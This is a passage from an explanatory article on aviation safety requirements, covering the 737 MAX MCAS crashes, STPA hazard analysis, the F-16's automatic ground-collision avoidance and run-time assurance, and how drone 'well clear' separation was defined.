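| Flight | Difference between the sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
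| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lion Air, the day before the crash | About 20 degrees | Took 3 minutes 40 seconds to recognize the problem and halt MCAS, using switches that cut off electric trim | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | About 20 degrees | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | About 59 degrees | Apparently cut off the electric trim with the nose still too low, then switched it back on, after which MCAS activated again | 157 people died |

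After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added the signs of a false reading to the flight manual and told pilots to leave the trim switched off for the rest of the flight. The directive still relied on pilots to stop MCAS, and the Ethiopian crash came four months later.

By September 2019, Boeing had developed a software update with additional protection. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was to require manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could set off, on the MAX and all other large aircraft. Another was to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and write those methods into the regulations. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that had already found the existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

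### Correct software and perfect software

Neither the Polish investigators nor the NTSB reported that code had departed from its requirements. In Rushby's terms, the software was apparently correct, since it met its written requirements, but not perfect. Rushby illustrates the difference with a fuel system, whose software is correct if it pumps fuel between the tanks exactly as the written requirements prescribe, but perfect only if it keeps the aircraft balanced and the engines supplied. A proof about the A320's braking code or about MCAS would probably have succeeded, but it would not have prevented the accidents.

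Rushby relied on incident reports and anecdotal evidence for the claim that flight software fails because of its requirements and not because of programming errors. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), Daniels draws the same conclusion from Ladkin's compendium of computer-related incidents on commercial aircraft. In most of those incidents, the software followed requirements that prescribed unsafe behavior in circumstances nobody had foreseen. Daniels gives the Warsaw accident as an example.

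Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems*, surveyed accidents in which a problem in one system spread to others. The systems that received bad data typically reacted as their requirements prescribed. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false angle-of-attack readings to the flight controls, which abruptly pitched the nose down, and 53 people went to the hospital. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the design was also at fault, because the flight controls did not adequately check whether the readings were reasonable. In 2018, MCAS also responded to false angle-of-attack readings.

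This evidence is limited to errors that caused an incident because, as Rushby points out, companies do not publish their internal data. It also concerns code that had already been through the costly checks of DO-178B or a similar process, which presumably removed most of the dangerous programming errors and left requirements as the main remaining source. So the evidence suggests that more proof of certified code would add little safety, but it is much less informative about code that has had no such checks.

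### How aviation learns its requirements

Commercial flight is nonetheless very safe. Daniels counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and no aircraft destroyed in passenger service because of a software failure. Rushby credits this partly to the industry investigating every accident and incident and using the lessons in later standards and certifications. Accident reports are therefore a source of requirements, and the fleet in service validates existing ones.

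Both wrote before the MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The crashes weaken the record, even if one doesn't count obeying a bad requirement as a software failure. But they don't refute the claim that investigation has made flying safer, and they help show what it depends on.

Learning from errors is acceptable only if people survive most of them. Pilots have often made this possible. When a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 in 2005, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that such rescues mean the industry has relied on automation less than it supposed, and that crews are becoming less able to perform them.

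Someone also has to recognize what a survivable error means. The Lion Air crew that landed safely had experienced the same malfunction that destroyed the aircraft the next day. The NTSB lists the problems the captain reported to an engineer afterward as disagreeing airspeeds, disagreeing altitudes and a warning light about pressure, with no mention of the automatic nose-down trim.

Lessons from one aircraft also apply only to similar ones. Rushby observes that all passenger aircraft are fundamentally alike and that only a few experienced companies build their systems, so a lesson from one type usually helps others. But similarity can also preserve a mistake. Boeing's assumptions about pilots presumably seemed well tested because they had worked for earlier models, but MCAS could repeat its command every few seconds while other alarms competed for the crew's attention.

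Finally, change has to be slow enough for people to apply the lessons in time. Generations of aircraft come 10 or 20 years apart, and the guidelines for their software appeared in 1982, with revisions in 1985, 1992 and 2012. Even at this pace, the weakness identified in 2002 remained when Boeing assessed MCAS. Rushby writes that this kind of learning is also threatened by outsourcing to companies without a tradition of safety and by a trend in some countries toward treating accidents as crimes.

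### Looking for missing requirements before an accident

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards at the design stage, including those that arise when no component fails. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
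3. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. For each dangerous case, they ask what information could lead the pilot or the software to act that way.

vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, show the method on software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust. This protects an aircraft during an aborted takeoff, but in flight it could leave the aircraft with too little thrust. Step 3 identifies the danger. Step 4 asks how the software could issue the command in flight, and one answer is that its inputs wrongly indicate that the aircraft is on the ground while actual thrust exceeds commanded thrust. The second condition needs no fault, since an engine takes time to slow down after a pilot pulls back the lever. The resulting requirement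 is that the software must never command a shutdown in flight, and the designers then have to decide how it can tell. The A320's designers faced the same question.

The results are ordinary sentences, but a report for Sandia National Laboratories presents a way to generate formal requirements from them.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an FAA-funded comparison of STPA with standard methods. About 20 experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already passed certification. A separate team collected records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service, and the experts saw these records only after they had applied STPA.

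The analysis found three flaws in approved systems that could make software shut down both engines. One flaw could cause this without any failure if a pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual under certain conditions. The records included two such shutdowns, in 2016 and 2018, and vanHoudt and Thomas report that the flaws behind them exactly matched the STPA findings. After the 2018 event, maintenance staff could not locate the problem because no component had failed.

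An earlier case is stronger evidence because the analysis came before the events. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, Rolls-Royce published an STPA analysis of an engine control system in 2014, after the system had passed its standard reviews and flown for two years. The analysis found 30 further causes of unsafe behavior. Similar systems on other aircraft, developed without STPA, then caused the double shutdowns. The first shutdown led to no changes, and new requirements and modified software came only after the second. Aviation responded more slowly here than its reputation suggests, even though a published analysis had already identified the problem.

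Most of the comparison's other findings are opinions. All the experts agreed that STPA identifies assumptions about automation and human behavior better than current practice. Sixty-nine percent said it would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably, 6 percent said it would not, and 25 percent did not answer. Those figures fit a group of 16 people, so 6 percent would be one person. The experts knew how the MAX had crashed when they answered, and some had missed part of the discussion about it. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, the method's manual. The published results do not show how many false alarms STPA raised, or whether the standard methods found anything that it missed.

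The engine findings are still hard to dismiss, because they concern specific flaws that appeared in service. But the method depends on the people who use it. Thomas and Van Houdt write that a team typically needs a facilitator with years of experience, and the analysts must choose the losses and think of the answers themselves. For MCAS, step 4 could have led Boeing to ask what else a crew would see and hear if a sensor failed. But Boeing would still have needed simulator trials with all the alarms active to learn how long the crew would take to respond.

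In 2024 the FAA had no guidance for companies that wanted to submit an STPA analysis, and the experts saw little reason for companies to volunteer one. A manufacturer that finds more hazards with a stronger method may face a longer certification than a competitor that did not look for them.

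## Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Engineers working on the US Air Force's F-16 had to decide how long an automatic system should wait before taking the controls from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. To find out, they had pilots fly toward the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance was designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't respond to it. F-16 pilots can become disoriented, fix their attention on a target, or lose consciousness in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

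The Air Force first tried warnings. A pilot needs time to react, so a warning has to sound early, often when the pilot already has the situation under control. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the technology's main limitation, because pilots learn to tune them out. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 received six manual warning systems and that its accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning also cannot help a pilot who has passed out. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time, so it can start later than a pilot would.

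### The safety envelope

A specification for "the aircraft must not hit the ground" has to account for speed as well as height. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory and its academic partners, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. The tutorial therefore distinguishes the allowable set, which contains every state that meets the requirement now, from a safe set, which contains only states from which the vehicle can go on meeting it.

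A safe set has to be forward invariant. This means that a vehicle that starts inside the set and follows a given control rule never leaves it:

*if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for every later time t*

Here x(t) is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, at time t. The set S must also lie within the allowable set. The largest such set that the vehicle's controls can keep invariant is its safety envelope, which control theorists call the viability kernel.

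Suppose an aircraft is descending toward flat ground at 100 meters per second. A recovery takes 0.5 second to begin, and the aircraft can then accelerate upward at 40 meters per second squared. The height it needs is:

*100 × 0.5 + 100² ÷ (2 × 40) = 50 + 125 = 175 meters*

With a heavier load, the same aircraft might manage only 30 meters per second squared:

*100 × 0.5 + 100² ÷ (2 × 30) = 50 + 167 = about 217 meters*

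From 200 meters, the lightly loaded aircraft can still recover and the heavily loaded one cannot, although the requirement is the same for both. If the designers assumed a pull-up acceleration of 40 meters per second squared and started every recovery at 175 meters, the heavily loaded aircraft would hit the ground at 50 meters per second. Speed has an even larger effect, because the height lost during the pull-up grows with the square of the speed. At 270 meters per second, even the lightly loaded aircraft needs about 1,050 meters.

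The arithmetic also illustrates invariance. Once the pull-up has begun, the aircraft is safe if its height is at least its descent rate squared, divided by 80. An aircraft that begins pulling up at 125 meters has 31.25 meters left when its descent has slowed to 50 meters per second, and 50² ÷ 80 is also 31.25. It stays on the edge of the safe set all the way down and stops descending just as it reaches the ground.

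### From a terrain map to a recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) came out of nearly three decades of research by Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. An early version in the mid-1980s used a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. In 1992 the engineers replaced the altimeter with a stored digital map of terrain heights, which let them write the requirement in terms of where the aircraft was going.

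Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, describe how the system works:

1. The satellite navigation system locates the aircraft on the terrain map.
2. The computer selects an area of the map to scan. This is usually a fan shape ahead of the aircraft, and it bends into the turn if the aircraft is turning. In a steep dive it is an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction.
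3. The computer divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which reduces the terrain to a profile in two dimensions.
4. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is always the same: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 g.
5. If any part of the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the flight controls carry out the recovery.

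A 5 g pull-up produces a force five times the aircraft's weight. In level flight, subtracting gravity leaves a net upward acceleration of about 39 meters per second squared, close to the 40 in the example.

The system has no formula for the safety envelope, which would be very complicated for a real aircraft over real mountains. Instead it tests whether the current state is inside by simulating the recovery. With a safety buffer added, the condition for taking over is roughly:

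*at some point ahead, the predicted recovery path is lower than the terrain plus the buffer*

The computer has access to everything in this condition, so a program can follow it directly. It prevents a crash only if the map, the satellite position and the prediction of the aircraft's performance are accurate enough. Hobbs and colleagues also note that a simulation checks separate points along a path, so it does not strictly prove that the path is clear between them, but they consider this good enough for most practical purposes.

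In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the student's aircraft level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The student came to during the maneuver and pulled harder.

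### Three requirements in order of priority

Griffin and colleagues list three top-level requirements, from which the engineers derived all the others:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not cause an accident.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must not prevent pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must prevent collisions with the ground.

In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) word the last two as "do not impede" and "avoid collision". Both versions put collision avoidance, the system's purpose, last. The system becomes inactive if preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from doing the mission.

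Hobbs and colleagues give a generalized selection of the detailed requirements. Some of them are:

| Heading | Examples of requirements |
| --- | --- |
| Do no harm | The recovery must not leave the aircraft uncontrollable; the pilot can interrupt it; it does not start during aerial refueling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed |
| Do not interfere | The recovery does not start during landing; the pilot can turn the system off or choose the level of protection; the terrain map is accurate enough to avoid nuisance recoveries |
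| Prevent collisions | The recovery starts when the predicted path meets the terrain plus buffers, consists of a roll and a pull-up, and ends as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain |

Much of the "do no harm" list comes from asking how the recovery itself could kill someone. If the navigation system wrongly reported which way up the aircraft was, Auto GCAS could roll it upside down and pull it into the ground. Separate software therefore checks the components and blocks the recovery if one has failed.

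Avoiding false recoveries ranks above preventing collisions because a pilot can switch the system off, which removes its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also gives avoiding nuisances a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with elevator doors, where designers accept many false alarms so that the doors never close on a person.

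Because of this ranking, the system goes into standby when the landing gear is down. Every normal landing is a flight toward the ground, so the system could otherwise interfere with it. F-16 operators also asked for protection during landing, but a study concluded that an automatic recovery would be hard to integrate there and could often activate unnecessarily. Griffin and colleagues write that flight tests showed Auto GCAS could have prevented all past F-16 ground collisions that happened with the gear up. The specification still does not cover collisions with the gear down.

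### Measuring when a recovery is a nuisance

The engineers could define hitting the ground with a map and a predicted path, but they had no comparable definition of "interfere". Fighter pilots fly low as part of their job, so a height that is alarming in one situation is routine in another. Earlier projects had defined a nuisance by distance above the ground, but the Auto GCAS engineers defined it by time.

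The engineers used a scale called "time available", which is how much longer the aircraft could continue before an immediate recovery would only just clear the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing and their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers used these results to set the limit at 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time available counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

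In the earlier example, 175 meters is the last height at which the lightly loaded aircraft can recover. At a steady descent rate of 100 meters per second, 1.5 seconds of time available adds 150 meters, so the system may take over anywhere between 325 and 175 meters. The lower limit came from flight dynamics and the upper one from pilots' tolerance.

Lyons and colleagues call the time between these limits the "nuisance budget". Designers can use it to allow for uncertainty. If they don't know whether the aircraft will manage 40 meters per second squared or only 30, they can start every recovery at 217 meters. For an aircraft that manages 40, this is 0.42 second early, well within the budget. The rest of the budget has to cover errors in the map and the satellite position. If these uncertainties had added up to more than 1.5 seconds, no setting would have both prevented collisions and satisfied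 the pilots, and the engineers would have needed better data or a lower standard.

Pilots also cared how the aircraft recovered. Lyons and colleagues found that a recovery had to be timely and aggressive, meaning that it uses much of the aircraft's ability to maneuver. They interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, who said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked that it flew the same wings-level pull-up they had learned in training.

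The 1.5-second figure was measured in a 1995 study with pilots who knew they were flying toward the ground and were waiting for the moment to act. A pilot in a mock battle might feel differently, and one flying low through a valley may want even less protection. Auto GCAS allows for some of this with two settings, a normal one and a "min" one that shrinks the buffers for low flying.

The system could also change the pilot behavior that the engineers measured. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as a recovery approaches. Test pilots found them helpful, but Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use them to fly closer to the ground than before. The design assumes that pilots fly as they did without Auto GCAS. Like Boeing's, this environmental assumption is about people, and only experience in service can test it.

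### The record so far

By the autumn of 2010, testers had flown 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. The engineers kept adjusting the specification afterward. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes to the path predictions and altitude buffers that widened the protection and made unnecessary recoveries less likely. The system entered service in late 2014.

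Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. On December 2, 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported a speech in which the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm gave the same figures as minimums. The Russian-language article also says Israel will install the system on its own F-16s. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

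*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) cites an earlier projection that Auto GCAS would save 11 F-16s and nine pilots over the remaining life of the fleet. The system has already exceeded both numbers. The latest count comes from the manufacturer, and deciding that a pilot would otherwise have crashed takes some judgment, though there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive. The count is weaker evidence for the Air Force Research Laboratory's estimate that the system can prevent 98 percent of these fatalities, because checking that estimate would also require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent.

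### Run-time assurance and Simplex

Auto GCAS, which contains no machine learning, is an example of run-time assurance, a design in which a trusted monitor checks a controller that nobody has fully verified and overrides it when a safety limit is near. The older form of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which switches between a primary controller that carries out the mission and a simpler backup controller that keeps the vehicle safe. On the F-16, the pilot is the primary controller and the roll and pull-up are the backup. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls the pilot the "black box" and the automatic system the "white box".

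Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory have written the rule as a formula in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022). In words, it is:

*If the primary controller's command would take the vehicle to a state in the safe set, send that command. Otherwise, send the backup controller's command.*

A vehicle that starts in the safe set never leaves it. If the monitor passes the primary command, the next state is in the set because the monitor has just checked it. If the monitor sends the backup command instead, the next state is in the set because the set is forward invariant under the backup controller. The same argument applies at every later step.

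The proof does not depend on how the primary controller works, so the controller could be a student pilot or a neural network, and engineers could replace it without repeating the proof. This is why *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* considers run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until researchers can prove enough about neural networks directly. ASTM has published a standard for using run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor should increase confidence in a system but does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

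Even the backup controller can be unverified. If the monitor stores the last recovery path that passed its safety check, the backup controller only has to propose new ones. The monitor accepts a new path if it passes the check. Otherwise, the vehicle can follow the stored path. Safety then depends entirely on the monitor, its model of the vehicle, and the definition of the safe set.

### Barrier functions

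Simplex does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function of the vehicle's state, usually written h, that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. A filter permits only commands that keep h from falling too fast:

*rate of change of h ≥ −c × h*

Here c is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The maximum rate at which h may decrease shrinks as h does and reaches zero at h = 0, so the state never leaves the set. For h to be a valid barrier function, every state in the set must have at least one available command that meets the condition. Among the commands that meet it, the filter picks the one closest to the primary controller's command.

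For the lightly loaded aircraft, ignoring the delay, h is the height minus the descent rate squared divided by 80. Take c as 1 per second. At a descent of 100 meters per second, the condition becomes:

*upward acceleration ≥ 40 × (1 − h ÷ 100)*

| Height | h | Least upward acceleration the filter allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 325 m | 200 | −40 m/s², so the pilot may still steepen the descent |
| 225 m | 100 | 0 |
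| 175 m | 50 | 20 m/s² |
| 125 m | 0 | 40 m/s² |

In a steady descent, the filter starts to pull at 225 meters. On the 1995 time scale, this is one second of time available, so it counts as nuisance-free. But the test pilots wanted a recovery to be aggressive as well as timely, and this one starts gently. A larger c makes the filter act later and harder. With c at 4 per second, it starts at 150 meters.

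The *Nuisance-free* design of 2025 combines a barrier function with a formal version of the pilots' preference, which requires at least one control to reach its limit before the aircraft gets to its closest point to the terrain. The simple filter above would fail this test because h stays above zero during the recovery, so the required acceleration never quite reaches 40. A program can now check a preference that engineers had to discover by flight test, though the limit still reflects what those pilots found acceptable.

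Barrier functions have flown on VISTA, a research version of the F-16, as *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports. Researchers disagree about how well they suit small computers and formal certification. Hobbs and colleagues present them as smoother than Simplex, which can chatter, or switch rapidly between controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a study of monitors for unverified high-performance controllers, instead lists chattering as a problem of barrier-function filters, along with the computing time they need to find the best command at each step. It favors Simplex where computing power and time are limited. Auto GCAS limits chattering by holding the recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

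A learned controller has no comfort threshold to measure. Hobbs and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as how often the monitor intervenes, how much it changes the command, and how large the safe set is. These are easy to compute, but someone still has to decide how much interference is acceptable for the mission.

### Dangers outside the envelope

Auto GCAS's envelope accounts only for one aircraft and the ground. A pull-up that clears a ridge could put the aircraft in the path of another, which a monitor with only a terrain map would not detect. Lockheed Martin and the US government have built a separate system for avoiding midair collisions and an integrated version that covers both ground and midair collisions.

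If an aircraft has both a ground monitor and a geofence like the one on the HACMS helicopter, its designers must decide which one it obeys when both are about to act. One experimental design copies a human pilot and deals with the most critical danger first, so it may cross the fence to avoid the ground. An integrated system could look for a maneuver that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues report that integration greatly increases cost and development time. If no maneuver avoids both, the designers have to rank the two in advance, as the Auto GCAS engineers ranked their three requirements. Crossing the fence is plainly better than hitting the ground if the fence marks the edge of a training area. If a crowded town lies on the other side, the choice depends on the danger to the people there, which neither monitor's envelope takes into account.

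## Rules for keeping vehicles apart, written as distances

Auto GCAS protects an aircraft from the ground, which is fixed and mapped. Other vehicles move, and their pilots and drivers have duties and rights of way. The law mostly states those duties in words and leaves pilots and drivers to judge what they mean in each case. Drones and self-driving cars need numbers instead, and engineers have supplied them for drones that must keep away from other aircraft and for cars that follow other cars.

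### How far is "well clear"?

US federal rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. *Detect & Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems* (Muñoz, 2015) quotes the rule that a pilot who must give way to another aircraft "may not pass over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear." The rule gives no distance, so pilots judge by eye whether they are well clear.

A drone's pilot sits on the ground, so the drone needs equipment that finds other aircraft and helps the pilot keep away from them. Engineers could not build or test this "detect and avoid" equipment until someone defined the separation it had to maintain. That job went to the Sense and Avoid Science and Research Panel, a US government group. According to *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Thipphavong, Cone and Lee, 2017), the panel coordinated research by NASA,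 MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory, then made a recommendation to the FAA and to RTCA, an organization that writes consensus standards for aviation.

The panel had a verbal definition to start from. *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria* (Johnson, Mueller and Santiago, 2015) reports that an FAA-sponsored workshop had described well clear as a distance at which neither aircraft would normally begin a maneuver to avoid a collision. On airliners, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) prompts such maneuvers by telling pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Much of the meaning of "well clear" therefore came from the TCAS thresholds. The distance also had to be large enough not to worry controllers and other pilots, but small enough not to disrupt traffic.

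Distance alone would be a poor measure, since two aircraft three miles apart may be flying in formation or half a minute from collision. TCAS uses an estimate of the time left, called tau, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. Tau fails when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft 1,000 feet apart and closing at 20 feet per second have a tau of 50 seconds, which sounds comfortable, but a turn by either could bring them together much sooner. The panel used a corrected version, modified tau. When the horizontal distance r is more than 4,000 feet and the aircraft are converging, it is:

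*modified tau = (r² − 4,000²) ÷ (r × closing speed)*

Within 4,000 feet it counts as zero. By the definition that RTCA adopted, a drone and another aircraft have lost well clear when all of these are true:

- Their altitudes differ by 450 feet or less.
- If both fly straight on, they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- Modified tau is 35 seconds or less.

Two aircraft at the same altitude that fly straight at each other, closing at 500 feet per second (about 300 knots), lose well clear when they are about 18,400 feet apart, roughly three nautical miles. If one instead overtakes the other, closing at 20 feet per second, they lose well clear at about 4,400 feet.

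### Where 4,000 feet, 35 seconds and 450 feet came from

The adopted numbers were one of several sets. The table also includes later definitions for smaller drones, which have no time element.

| Definition | Horizontal miss distance | Modified tau | Time to the same altitude | Vertical separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large drones, candidate | 6,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 475 ft |
| Large drones, candidate | 4,000 ft | 35 s | None | 700 ft |
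| Large drones, adopted | 4,000 ft | 35 s | None | 450 ft |
| Mid-sized drones meeting aircraft without transponders | 2,200 ft | None | None | 450 ft |
| Small drones, proposed | 2,000 ft | None | None | 250 ft |

RTCA's committee first announced agreement on the 700-foot version. Inside GNSS's *RTCA Standards Committee Grapples with UAS Collision Avoidance Rules* reports that this version was the best at minimizing TCAS instructions to other aircraft, though the committee still had concerns about how it would work in operation. One difficulty is that controllers may separate an aircraft flying by instruments from one flying visually by 500 feet of altitude, a figure that FAA (2026) still lists. Under a 700-foot definition, a drone that a controller had separated properly could therefore violate well clear. Johnson's team notes that 450 feet is below the controllers' figure. Fern and Roberts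 still show 700 feet as the threshold for the mildest alert the drone's pilot receives.

The panel also set a limit on the risk of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *A quantitatively derived NMAC analog for smaller unmanned aircraft systems* (2020) explains that engineers count these events because real collisions are too rare, even in simulation, to support good statistics. The measure is the share of well-clear violations that would end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft took avoiding action.

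The published figures for that share differ. Johnson and colleagues write that the panel tuned the 475-foot and 700-foot candidates to 1.5 percent. *Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid* (Serres 2019), a presentation for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives a limit of 5 percent and an achieved figure of 2.2 percent. The change in height probably accounts for most of the gap. Cutting 700 feet to 450 removes many harmless violations but keeps the near-collisions, so a larger share of the remaining violations end in near-collisions. If violations fell in proportion to height, 1.5 percent would become 1.5 × 700 ÷ 450, or about 2.3 percent, even though the traffic was no more dangerous.

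All these percentages depend on how other aircraft fly. To find out how often drones would lose well clear, Johnson's team simulated thousands of drone missions among visual traffic rebuilt from military radar records, which covered 24 days in 2012 with about 23,000 flights a day. NASA's *Overview of ACES Simulation for Evaluating SARP Well-Clear Definitions* describes how the simulation also marked each encounter in which TCAS on the other aircraft would have issued an instruction. Thipphavong's team cites an estimate that a drone without detect-and-avoid equipment would lose well clear about once every 50 flight hours. Replaying real traffic is a reasonable way to validate an assumption about the world, and a better one than Boeing had for its assumption about pilots, but these records date from before large numbers of drones were flying.

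### Proving things about a definition

NASA's formal methods group contributed something that radar records could not. Dutle (2024), in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, recounts that the panel at first considered experimental evidence, pilots' experience and other subjective measures. NASA then listed properties that any sensible definition should have, and used the proof assistant PVS to find out which candidates had them:

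- **Symmetry.** Both aircraft reach the same answer about whether they are well clear.
- **Local convexity.** If both fly straight on, there is at most one period of violation, so an alert cannot vanish and then come back.
- **Convergence.** Any such period includes the moment when the aircraft are closest, so an alert does not end too soon.
- **Extensibility.** Smaller thresholds produce a smaller volume inside the larger one, so alerts grow more severe step by step.

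These properties are easy to violate by accident. A designer might draw an ellipse around each aircraft, longer in front than at the sides. If aircraft A then crossed in front of aircraft B, A could be inside B's ellipse while B was outside A's, and only one pilot would think there was a problem. *A Family of Well-Clear Boundary Models*, by Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, shows that a definition using plain tau can lack local convexity. As two aircraft pass at a distance, their closing speed falls to zero, so tau rises sharply just when they are nearest. Modified tau avoids this. The paper also proves that, for the same thresholds, a definition using modified tau covers every violation that one using plain tau does.

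The panel accepted symmetry and local convexity as necessary conditions for any definition, and also required the well-clear volume to be larger than the one TCAS uses. According to Muñoz, these conditions helped the panel discard two of three proposed definitions.

The flight guidance engineers proved that a model met its requirements. NASA's group instead proved properties of the requirement itself before anyone had adopted it, which is an unusual use of proof and close to validation. The theorems could rule out incoherent definitions but could not choose among coherent ones, because symmetry holds whether the threshold is 4,000 feet or 40. The numbers had to come from simulation and from bargaining among the people they would affect.

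NASA then wrote algorithms for the adopted definition and named them DAIDALUS. Given the positions and velocities of two aircraft, DAIDALUS computes the period in which they will have lost well clear, the turns and climbs that would cause or prevent this, and an alert level. One theorem, in plain words, is:

*A time t is in the computed period if and only if the aircraft, flying on as projected, will have lost well clear t seconds from now.*

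The theorem assumes that position data is accurate and that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. The proofs cover a mathematical model, while drones run versions of it written in Java or C++. NASA checks these versions by comparing their outputs with the model's on automatically generated test cases. According to NASA's *Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS)*, RTCA included the algorithms in an appendix to DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid equipment.

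RTCA's draft of that standard also defined a region in which a drone's equipment restricts its advice about climbing and descending, because a drone that climbs to get well clear can make matters worse when TCAS is telling an airliner to climb. The draft combined a test of how soon the aircraft would meet horizontally with two vertical conditions, both of which had to be true: the aircraft would reach the same altitude within 50 seconds, and they would pass within 800 feet of each other vertically. Two aircraft in level flight 500 feet apart vertically never reach the same altitude, so the draft left them outside the region, although TCAS can issue an instruction in that situation. Thipphavong and colleagues compared the draft with two alternatives in 1.3 million simulated encounters, and RTCA accepted a version that joins the vertical conditions with "or" instead of "and".

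### Different numbers for different drones

The adopted definition works only if a drone can detect other aircraft from far enough away. Detecting an aircraft without a transponder at that range takes a radar weighing more than 50 pounds, which many mid-sized drones can't carry. Such an aircraft doesn't have TCAS either, so one of the main reasons for the large volume doesn't apply. In a simulation of a million encounters described by Serres, detect-and-avoid equipment reduced near mid-air collisions to about 2 to 3 percent of the number without it, whether it used the original volume or any of four smaller ones. RTCA's committee chose 2,200 feet by 450 feet, with no time element. The rule of conduct was unchanged, but its definition now depended partly on what a drone's sensors could detect.

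For small drones, the research panel proposed 2,000 feet by 250 feet, according to AOPA's *Safe separation defined*. ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements* describes a project to validate such thresholds, because their support came largely from simulations without avoidance equipment. Nobody had yet assessed them as a whole against the right-of-way rules, the limits of sensors, or the way other pilots react. Such validation matters more as drones fly farther from their operators. The general US rule for flights beyond the operator's sight was still under federal review in early December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

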